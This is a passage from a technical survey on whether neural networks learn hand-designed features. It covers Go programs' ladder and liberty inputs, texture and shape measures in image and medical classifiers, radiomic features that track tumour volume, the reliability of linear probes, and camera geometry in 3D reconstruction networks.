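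### AlphaGo's 48 input planes

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside it are its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can capture it by filling that point.

In a Go ladder, which is a different pattern from a ladder in Hex, the attacker puts a group in atari, leaving it one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one away again. This continues diagonally across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses the whole group, or reaches a friendly stone, called a ladder breaker, and escapes.

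DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo's policy network took 48 planes as input, each a grid with one number for each intersection on the board.

| Planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | The player's stones, the opponent's stones and empty points |
| 8 | How many turns ago each stone was played |
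| 8 | The liberties of each group |
| 8 | The liberties a group would have after a move |
| 16 | How many stones a move would capture or put in atari on the player's own side |
| 2 | Whether a move would succeed in capturing by a ladder or escaping from one |
| 3 | Whether a move is legal and sensible, and two constant planes |

A hand-written program computed the ladder planes using a small search. DeepMind also trained versions of the policy network to predict human moves from smaller sets of planes, and played them without search against the full version.

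| Planes supplied | Human moves predicted | Games won against the full version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (stones and a constant) | 47.6% | 25% |
| 12 (adding the age of stones) | 54.7% | 30% |
| 20 (adding liberties) | 54.7% | 38% |
| 48 (all) | 55.4% | 50% |

Adding liberty counts as inputs left the network's accuracy unchanged but increased its share of wins. A plausible reason is that a wrong liberty count matters in few positions but can lose the game in those. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that the feature was useless.

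### AlphaGo Zero and its late grasp of ladders

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, received only 17 planes as input. Sixteen showed each side's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the last showed whose turn it was. Like AlphaZero, it learned only from self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

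This result is weak evidence about the effect of the inputs because AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture. Silver and colleagues compared architectures on the same training games. Using a residual network, in which each block adds to the output of the previous one, raised the program's rating by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks raised it by about 600 more.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same architecture, search and self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but kept the hand-engineered inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master had also started from human games and used quick simulated games, guided by hand-written patterns, to help evaluate positions. The match shows that a program can play at a superhuman level without hand-engineered inputs, but any of these differences could have weakened Master, so the inputs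 may have done no harm.

Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in training, although human players learn them early. This may be partly because a ladder can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Each convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so a block of two layers can carry information at most two points in any direction. Twenty blocks are enough to cross the board, but many layers have to carry the information before the network benefits. Strong players also rarely play out a ladder once they know who will win it, which leaves few examples to learn from.

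### KataGo's computed inputs

David Wu restored some of the computed inputs in KataGo, an open-source program that otherwise learns much as AlphaZero does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes 18 input planes, nine of which contain hand-engineered features. Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and four concern ladders. The other two mark areas that an algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row.

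To measure the value of these features, Wu trained a version of KataGo for about two days without them and without two small rules that shorten the endgame. It reached a rating of 1168, compared with 1329 for the full program, which should therefore win about 72% of games against it. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training as the full one to reach 1168. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeds without such features but is "far from obsoleting them". Still, the features account for only a small part of KataGo's advantage over ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which KataGo overtook with about a fiftieth of the computation.

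The experiment was too short to show whether the reduced version would eventually catch up. If it would, the features shorten training but are not necessary.

Wu gained slightly more by using hand-chosen quantities as training targets. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game, and without these targets it needed about 1.65 times as much training. A probe that finds ownership in KataGo is therefore no evidence that the network would learn the concept without being trained on it.

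### Unnecessary inputs and absent representations

Write x for the board and g(x) for a feature that a rule computes from it, such as the outcome of a ladder. A network that receives both computes

f(x, g(x))

This depends only on x, so a large enough network that receives only the board could compute the same thing. With the extra input, the network doesn't have to learn g, and the experiments in backgammon and Go measure how much that helps.

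If a network without the ladder input plays as well as one with it, the input was unnecessary for that level of play, possibly for one of several reasons. The network may have learned to compute the outcome of ladders, or some rougher substitute. The search may handle ladders by playing them out move by move. Or ladders may decide too few games to matter. A network can also play strongly without a good grasp of ladders. ELF OpenGo had no ladder input and reached the top level, yet it often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

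To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train pairs of networks that differ only in whether they receive the ladder planes, compare the moves they choose without search, and then probe every layer for the outcome of ladders. The test positions should include working and broken ladders with identical stones where the ladder starts, since otherwise a probe could succeed from the local shape alone.

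A high probe score would not show that the network with the ladder planes computes the ladder's outcome, because a linear probe can read the outcome from the network's input. For the network without those planes, the raw-input and untrained-network controls would help show whether it computes the outcome, and intervening on its activations would test whether it uses the outcome.

Researchers have a simpler way to test whether the network with the ladder planes uses them. They can change the ladder input without changing the stones, which is much cleaner than intervening on hidden activations.

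### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, carried out part of this programme on Leela Zero, which is an open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero and has no ladder input. Du chose it over KataGo because KataGo receives ladder information as input planes, which would have made the question uninteresting.

Du built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker stood in the ladder's path. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% with no breaker and 3.4% with one. It had therefore learned to judge at least simple ladders, but it did much worse on ladders shorter or longer than those in the test set.

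Du then copied activations from the position with a breaker into the network while it processed the position without one. If L is the logarithm of the move's probability, the effect of the copying is

(L after copying − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker)

Copying one of the 256 channels in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to the move's probability falling from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. These figures are for ladders running in one diagonal direction, but the other directions appear to have similar channels.

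This is good evidence that Leela Zero uses information about ladder breakers, but the channel is not a copy of AlphaGo's ladder input. When Du moved one stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same. The channel seems to encode whether a suitable stone lies along the diagonal, and other parts of the network must compute whether there is a ladder. Leela Zero has split the hand-written feature into parts, much as Leela Chess Zero appears to split some tactical concepts among several units.

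### Atari, liberties and the life of groups

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed two Go policy networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The probes predicted whether a comment, drawn from 10,000 annotated games, mentioned a term such as "atari" or "ko" (a rule against repeating positions). Probes on the later layers predicted this best. But commentators mention an atari when it is worth discussing, so the probes may partly detect how important it is. Probing for labels computed from the board would show whether the networks represent atari itself.

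In a comment on Du's post, Wu points to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari, and suspects that it relies on many rules of thumb instead of a general method of counting liberties. He also expects it to track something closer to what expert players call fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two literal liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first connect to avoid being captured. A probe for literal liberties could therefore score poorly because the network has learned a more useful count, as may have happened with king safety in Stockfish.

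Wu suggests starting with eyes, which are empty points that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Miscounted eyes may also explain why top Go programs, even when they search very deeply, reliably lose to an attack described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attack gets them to misjudge a group that forms a ring. Wu hypothesizes that information passes around the ring and the network cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network might then count part of an eye more than once and treat the group as safe.

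Giving KataGo computed liberty counts, a related feature, did not prevent this weakness. The attack also works to some extent on Leela Zero, which has no such input. Researchers could test Wu's explanation by training a probe for eyes on ordinary groups and applying it to rings. If the probe's count was too high, and correcting the activations made the network's evaluation reflect the danger, that would be the kind of misrepresentation that Harding's account requires.

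KataGo remains a state-of-the-art open-source program, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*. Its lead over Leela Zero doesn't show that computed inputs win in the long run, because Leela Zero's developers stopped training it in 2021. Researchers have also begun to build language models that recommend Go moves and explain them. Earlier work found that these models can choose an appropriate move but misuse Go terms when explaining it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) introduces a test of whether they recognise terms like "atari". A wrong explanation is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, since the part that chooses the move may represent it correctly.

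## Image classifiers and hand-designed texture and shape measures

Before neural networks became the standard method for image recognition around 2012, nobody could write a rule that decides whether a photograph contains a horse, so engineers wrote rules for measuring simpler quantities, such as edges and textures, and trained a classifier on the results. Medical researchers still use many of these measures. Finding the same measures inside a diagnostic network could help explain its diagnoses in terms doctors know.

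### Edges, local descriptors and texture statistics

The simplest of these rules is an edge filter. It might subtract each pixel's brightness from that of the pixel to its right, which gives a large number at a vertical edge and nearly zero in a plain area. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) divides an image into small cells and adds up the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, giving a rough description of shape. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) finds distinctive points, such as corners, and records the edge directions around each one relative to the point's own size and orientation. The description therefore changes little when an object turns or moves closer to the camera.

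A bag-of-features system groups similar descriptors into "visual words", counts how often each word occurs in an image and passes the counts to a classifier. It ignores where the words occur, so a dismantled bicycle provides the same evidence as a complete one.

For texture, Haralick and colleagues proposed a set of statistics in 1973. These start from P(i, j), the share of neighbouring pixel pairs in which the first pixel has grey level i and the second has grey level j. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, give the formula for one of them, contrast:

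contrast = Σ (i − j)² P(i, j)

The two tiny images below contain the same nine grey levels in different places.

| Image A | Image B |
|---|---|
| 0 0 2 | 0 2 0 |
| 0 1 2 | 2 0 2 |
| 1 1 2 | 1 1 1 |

Pairing each pixel with its right-hand neighbour gives six pairs per image. In image A, the squared differences are 0, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the contrast is 7/6, or about 1.17. In image B, they are 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, so the contrast is about 2.67. Both images have the same average brightness, so contrast measures how the grey levels are arranged. The discussion below also uses two other Haralick statistics. The angular second moment, Σ P(i, j)², is high when most pairs are of a few kinds, as in a regular pattern. Correlation is high when a pixel's grey level is a good predictor of its neighbour's.

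Hand-designed texture and shape measures are still in use. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes many systems that combine them with features from a neural network.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a neural network could do if it had to ignore the layout of the image, as the old bag-of-features systems did. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. Each unit in the last layer then depends on only a small square patch of the image. The new network, BagNet, turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 features h(p) and scores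 a class c as

score(c) = average over all patches of w(c) · h(p)

where w(c) is a list of weights for that class. Each patch contributes independently of the others, and its position makes no difference.

| System | Patch width | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older bag-of-features systems | varies | up to 75% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 87.6% |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. BagNet-17 matched the top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that persuaded many researchers to abandon hand-engineered features, although each of BagNet-17's patches covers only about 0.6% of the image.

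BagNet combines evidence the way older systems did, but it learns its features h(p) from training instead of using hand-designed descriptors. Brendel and Bethge did not test whether these features resemble SIFT or HOG. Their result shows that local evidence is enough to classify much of ImageNet, which is a fact about the task as well as the network.

Because the score is an average over patches, anyone can see which patches produced it. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. They recognised book jackets by their text and so confused them with printed T-shirts. In one image, green pieces of cucumber led both BagNet-33 and a standard network, VGG-16, to mistake a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple.

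### How closely standard networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work similarly. The class scores of VGG-16 correlated at 0.70 with those of a BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with BagNet-17 and 0.88 with BagNet-33. They treat this as only a first hint, since any two accurate classifiers will agree on most images.

Next, they scrambled images with a texture-synthesis program that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. But this test favours VGG-16, because the program matches statistics of a network's hidden activations and so tends to preserve whatever such a network responds to. The program also does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, two later families of networks.

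A more direct test checks whether separate parts of the image contribute independently. Let ℓ(x) be the score for a class and δᵢ the change made by masking patch i. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches together lowers the score by the sum of their separate effects:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it more, which means they combine evidence across larger distances.

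Brendel and Bethge used BagNets to choose the 100 most important 8×8-pixel patches of an image, about 13% of its area. They masked these patches and measured the probability that other networks still gave to their original answers. For comparison, they also chose patches with DeepLIFT, a method that traces a decision back through the tested network itself.

| Network | Probability after masking DeepLIFT's patches | Probability after masking BagNet-17's patches |
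|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

BagNet-17 found patches whose masking hurt the tested network's predictions, without any access to that network. The networks must therefore depend on many of the same parts of the image, though they may process those parts differently. Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks had improved on the old systems mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. Their evidence supports this much better for VGG-16, which dates from 2014, than for the deeper networks.

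### Local shape instead of texture

At about the same time, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to name the object the texture came from, while people named the object the shape came from.

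*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with this experiment. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave the network more evidence for the texture's class. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

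Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of image information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% when a filter smoothed surfaces but preserved edges. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall shape. It kept only 28% with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, compared with 76% for people. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% on the 6×6 test, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

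The 83% figure fits Brendel and Bethge's account, because rearranging large tiles did little harm. The 28% figure suggests that the local evidence consists largely of contours and object parts, not just surface patterns. Brendel and Bethge had also noticed that most of BagNet's evidence lay around the shapes of objects.

The comparison between texture and shape is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling a 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. Modern training often includes cut-and-pasted images, so some of the improvement may come from exposure to similar edges.

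The same method gave different results in other fields. Medical networks relied most on colour, while satellite-image networks relied more on texture. Haralick's statistics use only grey levels, so they may miss much of what a medical network responds to.

### Regression concept vectors

To find out whether a network responds to a particular texture statistic, researchers need a probe for it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, extended an earlier method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). TCAV trains a classifier to detect whether a concept is present. Their version predicts a number, such as contrast, from the activations h(x) at one layer:

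c(x) = v · h(x) + error

The vector v, scaled to length 1, is the regression concept vector. It is the weight vector of a linear probe, and it gives the direction in which the predicted feature increases fastest. If f(x) is the network's output, its sensitivity to a small step in that direction is

S(x) = v · ∂f(x)/∂h(x)

A positive S(x) means that the step raises the output. Graziani and colleagues summarise the sensitivities over many images in two ways. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is positive, so 0.5 indicates no consistent direction. The bidirectional relevance score also takes account of how well the probe works:

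Br = r² × mean of S / standard deviation of S

With an r² of 0.6, a mean sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, Br is 0.3. Each feature's Br is then divided by the largest absolute Br of any feature, so the scores lie between −1 and 1.

Br is meant to reflect the size of a feature's influence, but the formula largely removes it. If every sensitivity doubles, the mean and standard deviation both double, so Br stays the same. A feature with a tiny but uniform effect can therefore outrank one with a large, variable effect. The rescaling also gives the top feature a score of 1 or −1 even if all the features are weak.

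### Texture in cell nuclei

Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue with about 92% accuracy. Pathologists grade breast tumours partly by the size, shape and texture of their cell nuclei. The researchers took 300 image patches from a separate dataset in which people had outlined the nuclei, and computed six features inside the outlines.

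Two of the six features, the eccentricity of the nuclei and their Euler number (a measure of connectedness), gave low and unstable r² values. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, reported the following results for the other four. They reduced each channel of the network to its maximum over the image before fitting the probe that gave the r² values shown.

| Feature | r², first layer | r², late layer | TCAV | Br |
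|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.01 | −1 |

Higher contrast pushed the network towards "tumour", and higher correlation pushed it towards "no tumour". Graziani and colleagues note that this agrees with the grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality. The result for area is ambiguous. Its mean sensitivity, and therefore its Br, was positive, but most individual sensitivities were negative.

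The network's estimate of whether the tissue is cancerous may be a confounder, since tumour nuclei tend to differ in texture, but it can explain only part of the result. In the 2018 study, contrast had the highest correlation with the network's output, 0.41. The output alone would therefore predict only about 17% of the variance in contrast, compared with the 63% that the late layer predicts.

The increase from the first layer to the late one suggests that the network computes something related to these textures. But the late layer also has many more channels, which give the probe more inputs, and the table includes no untrained network of the same size. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers checked that random target values gave an r² of zero or less, but this check, like others that use shuffled targets, rules out very little.

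### When the probe's direction misleads

Even an accurate probe can give a misleading sensitivity. Suppose that one unit holds the feature plus some unrelated quantity n, and another holds n alone:

h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n

The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so v points along (1, −1). If the network's output depends only on h₂, changing the feature c has no effect on the output. Yet S(x) is about −0.71, because v includes h₂, which the probe uses to cancel n. S(x) therefore indicates an influence of c that does not exist.

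To avoid this, researchers could change the feature in the image itself. They could raise only the contrast inside the nuclei and compare the change in the network's output with the change S(x) predicts.

### Vessel shape in the retinas of premature babies

The second medical case is retinopathy of prematurity, a disease that can blind premature babies. Doctors grade the retinal blood vessels as normal, pre-plus or plus, and plus disease usually needs prompt treatment. Older software computed the curvature, width and tortuosity of the vessels. One tortuosity measure divides a vessel's length by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a vessel 6 millimetres long whose ends are 5 millimetres apart scores 1.2.

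Graziani, Brown and colleagues, in *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of Retinopathy of Prematurity*, chose six of 143 hand-designed features and looked for them in a network trained to assign the three severity grades. Median curvature had the largest influence, with a Br score of −1 for normal images and 1 for plus images. Average vessel width scored −0.99 and 0.56, and median tortuosity scored almost zero and 0.56.

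Another network had reduced each image to a black-and-white map of the vessels before the classifier received it, which removed the vessels' colour and everything around them. Any successful classifier therefore had to rely on the shape and arrangement of the vessels, so the result is weaker evidence of what a network would use in the original photograph.

The probes also recovered much of the information from layers near the input. In the 2020 study, which averaged each channel over the image, r² ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 in the first layer and from 0.56 to 0.76 in the last layer tested. For one measure of width, r² fell from 0.69 to 0.64. The network therefore seems mostly to preserve these vessel measures, making them only modestly easier to recover with a linear probe.

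Disease severity may also have inflated these scores. The 2020 study fitted each probe to normal and plus images together, so a direction that only separates the two groups would partly predict tortuosity, which is higher in plus disease. The earlier study fitted the groups separately, and its probes for tortuosity failed on normal images. The network could fail to encode tortuosity within the normal group, or tortuosity could vary too little there to measure. The 2020 study also improved the probing method, so the difference between the two studies' results may not be due to disease severity.

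The test set contained 817 normal images, 148 pre-plus and 20 plus. The network's accuracy was 81.5%, slightly below the 82.9% it would have achieved by calling every image normal. It ranked images by severity well, scoring 0.93 for plus disease on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the conclusions about plus disease are based on very few images.

*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes a later use of regression concept vectors on mammograms, with a new score meant to overcome the shortcomings of the Br and TCAV scores. The study's features came from radiomics, which computes hundreds of measures from medical scans. A better score cannot correct for a radiomic feature that measures something other than its name suggests.

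### A texture measure that tracked tumour volume

In 2014, Aerts and colleagues published a radiomic signature, a weighted combination of four features selected from 440 candidates, that predicted how long patients with lung or head and neck cancer would survive. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) reports that other researchers confirmed the signature's predictions on three further datasets and that more than a thousand papers cited it.

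Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, refitted the signature and then shuffled the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in the scans, which destroys the texture but keeps the tumour's outline. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs for which a model correctly predicts who will live longer. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

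| Predictor | Concordance index, head and neck cancer |
|---|---|
| Signature, original scans | 0.64 |
| Signature, shuffled scans | 0.64 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

Three of the four features had correlations with tumour volume between 0.76 and 0.99. The highest were for the texture feature grey-level nonuniformity (0.97 and 0.99 in the two datasets) and a filtered version of it.

Its formula explains why. A run is a line of adjacent voxels with the same grey level. If nᵢ is the number of runs at level i and N is the total number of runs, then

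grey-level nonuniformity = Σ nᵢ² / N

Grey-level nonuniformity increases with a tumour's size even when the texture stays the same. If a tumour has 100 runs divided equally among four grey levels, its score is 4 × 25² / 100 = 25. A tumour twice as large with the same texture has 200 runs, so its score is 4 × 50² / 200 = 50. Haralick's contrast avoids this problem because it averages over pairs of pixels. The signature's intensity feature, energy, also increases with size because it adds up the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour.

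Welch and colleagues suspect that the selection process favoured such features, because Aerts and colleagues had looked for measures that stayed stable between scans and predicted survival, and volume does both. Putz and Fietkau point out that the shape feature, compactness, was largely unrelated to volume and did improve the predictions. They add that in the original study, combining the signature with volume raised the concordance index slightly in all three test datasets, by 0.01 to 0.03. Welch and colleagues also used different software and a different head and neck dataset, so their analysis wasn't an exact replication.

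Features outside this signature can also track tumour volume. *Stability of radiomics features in apparent diffusion coefficient maps* found 73 features with a correlation above 0.8 with tumour volume in scans that measure the movement of water in tissue. Of these, 63 were texture features or filtered versions of them. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* calls such measures "mixture" features because they combine size and pattern in proportions that vary from tumour to tumour. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume confounding effects*, nearly 30% of the features correlated strongly with volume, and the rest could not separate patients by risk.

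### What a probe for this "texture" would find

A probe may predict a texture feature accurately from a network's activations just because the feature is correlated with tumour size. Suppose that a probe predicts grey-level nonuniformity with an r² of 0.95, and that this feature's correlation with tumour volume is 0.97. A network that encoded only volume would allow an r² of about 0.94. The probe therefore explains at most a further 1% of the variance, out of the 6% that volume leaves unexplained, which is weak evidence that the network has learned to measure texture.

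As in the king-safety example, an intervention would not reveal the mistake, because it would mainly make the network treat the tumour as larger. Unlike in that example, the probe can match the feature almost perfectly, and the mistake is in the feature's name.

To test for texture, researchers could compare tumours of equal volume, or subtract the part of the feature that volume predicts and train a probe on the remainder.

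Neural networks' predictions often track tumour volume. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* compared models that predict survival. The predictions of two models built on hand-engineered features had correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 with tumour volume, and those of two out of three convolutional networks had correlations above 0.5. The best model that used only images had a correlation of 0.22 and predicted survival better than volume alone, so image-based predictions can reflect more than tumour size.

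The same doubt applies to texture features combined with a network's own. Hou and colleagues describe a model that predicts how lung tumours respond to immunotherapy, in which five of the nine most important predictors were hand-engineered texture features. They suggest that the tumour's complexity may affect the response. Evaluating this suggestion requires knowing how strongly those five features correlate with volume.

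### Probes that learn the background

Even when a concept has the right name, a probe can learn something that often appears alongside the concept instead of the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied this with 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These concepts come from human labels, not hand-engineered features, but the probes work the same way.

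For each object, they trained a linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, such as a pasture with no horse. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the object. Although none of their training images contained the object, the second probes detected real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for chance.

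The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Probes for a sink and a toilet, which often appear in the same room, scored only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the normal probes' accuracy comes from things that appear with the object.

This experiment probably overstates the problem. The second probe's training images were selected for their high values along the first probe's direction, so the second probe will tend to recover a similar direction whatever the first one had learned. Information about real horses therefore reached the second probe through the choice of images.

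A test with new backgrounds provides better evidence. The researchers kept each object but replaced everything around it with part of a random image, and called accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They compared normal probes with probes trained to match the object's outline, and also tried a version of each that gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

| Probe | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
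|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Standard, same weights everywhere | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Outline-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Outline-trained, same weights everywhere | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The standard probe's accuracy fell almost to chance. Some of that loss may have come from the unnatural look of the pasted images rather than the missing background. But the outline-trained probes were tested on the same images and lost much less accuracy. They were less accurate on ordinary images, so someone who chose probes by that measure alone would have rejected the ones that depended least on the background.

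The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline. To calculate the evidence at each position, the researchers multiply the activations by the probe's weights, sum the results, and add an equal share of the probe's constant term. The standard probe scored only 16%. Some of the evidence outside the outline may still concern the object, because each position in such a late layer depends on a large part of the image.

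Their third measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether the probe's output stays stable when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. If Δh is the change in the activations and v has length 1, then

robustness = 1 − average of |v · Δh| / ‖Δh‖

The standard probe's robustness score was 0.938 for new backgrounds and at least 0.978 for the other changes. A random direction would score about 0.997, because the layer has about 100,000 activations and, in a space that large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. A high score alone therefore shows very little, but robustness can help compare probes that also detect the concept.

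Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found signs of genuine concepts. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other categories. Several late layers showed no such effect, although probes usually become more accurate with depth. The researchers recommend choosing a layer by how well its probes match the concept, not only by their accuracy.

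Researchers could run similar tests on the texture probes used in pathology. Graziani and colleagues computed their Haralick features only inside the nuclei, so replacing the surrounding tissue leaves the true values unchanged. If the probe's predictions changed substantially, the probe would be relying on the surrounding tissue. Researchers could then alter the texture inside the nuclei and check that the predictions follow the recomputed values.

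## 3D reconstruction networks and classical camera geometry

The quantities in classical 3D reconstruction have exact definitions and proofs behind them, unlike a texture statistic, which can turn out to measure tumour size. Software for recovering a scene from photographs used to compute these quantities one after another. Neural networks now produce the scene in a single pass, and researchers have looked inside them for the same quantities.

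### From matched points to a 3D scene

Classical programs, of which COLMAP is the most popular, work in stages. They find distinctive points in each photograph, traditionally with SIFT, and pair up points that look alike. Many pairs are wrong, so the programs search for a geometric relation that most pairs satisfy and discard the pairs that don't fit it. From this relation they calculate each camera's pose (its position and direction). They then triangulate each point by finding where the rays from the two cameras meet. Finally, bundle adjustment shifts all the cameras and points together until the points project as closely as possible to where they appear in the photographs.

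The relation is called the epipolar constraint. A point in one photograph could lie anywhere along a ray from the camera, and from the other camera that ray looks like a line. The matching point must be on this line. If x = (u, v, 1) and x′ = (u′, v′, 1) are the positions of one scene point in two photographs, then

x′ᵀFx = 0

The fundamental matrix F is a 3×3 grid of numbers that depends only on the cameras:

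F = K′⁻ᵀ [t]ₓ R K⁻¹

Here R and t are the rotation and shift that convert the first camera's coordinates to the second's, [t]ₓ is the matrix form of the cross product with t, and K and K′ describe the two cameras' focal lengths and image centres.

Suppose that two identical cameras face the same way, one metre apart horizontally, and that the image units make K and K′ identity matrices. F then has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and x′ᵀFx equals v′ − v. A point that appears at (0.5, 0.25) in the left photograph and (0.25, 0.25) in the right one satisfies the constraint. Its depth is the distance between the cameras divided by the horizontal shift, 1/0.25 = 4 metres. A false match at (0.25, 0.40) gives 0.15 instead of 0, so the software can reject it. But the constraint only requires the match to lie on the line v′ = 0.25, so a false match at (0.1, 0.25) passes and would put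 the point 2.5 metres away.

The software has to estimate F from the matches. Each match gives one linear equation in the nine entries of F, and eight matches are enough because multiplying F by a constant doesn't affect the equations. Because some matches are false, the software fits F to many small random samples of matches and keeps the version that fits the most matches overall.

### Reconstruction in one pass

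*DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) replaced these stages with a transformer that takes two photographs and no camera information. The transformer divides each photograph into square patches. Self-attention layers pass information between patches of the same photograph, and cross-attention layers pass it between the two photographs. The network outputs a pointmap, which gives every pixel of both photographs a 3D position in the first camera's coordinates. Training reduces the distance between these positions and the true ones, and nothing in the architecture enforces the laws of geometry.

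VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a network that accepts anything from one image to hundreds. It alternates 24 layers of attention within each image with 24 layers of global attention across all images. Each image also has a camera token, an extra list of activations from which the network's final stage predicts the camera's parameters. On a dataset it had not trained on, VGGT scored 85.3 out of 100 for camera pose in about 0.2 seconds, while COLMAP with learned matching scored 45.2 in about 15 seconds. Adding bundle adjustment raised VGGT's score to 93.5, so the older optimisation method still corrects errors in the network's predictions.

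### What the training targets already imply

Finding a classical quantity with a probe is less surprising if the training data included that quantity or another from which it can be calculated.

| Quantity | DUSt3R | VGGT |
|---|---|---|
| 3D position of each pixel | Trained directly | Trained directly |
| Depth | Implied | Trained directly |
| Cameras | Implied | Trained directly |
| Matching points | Implied | Trained directly, as point tracks |
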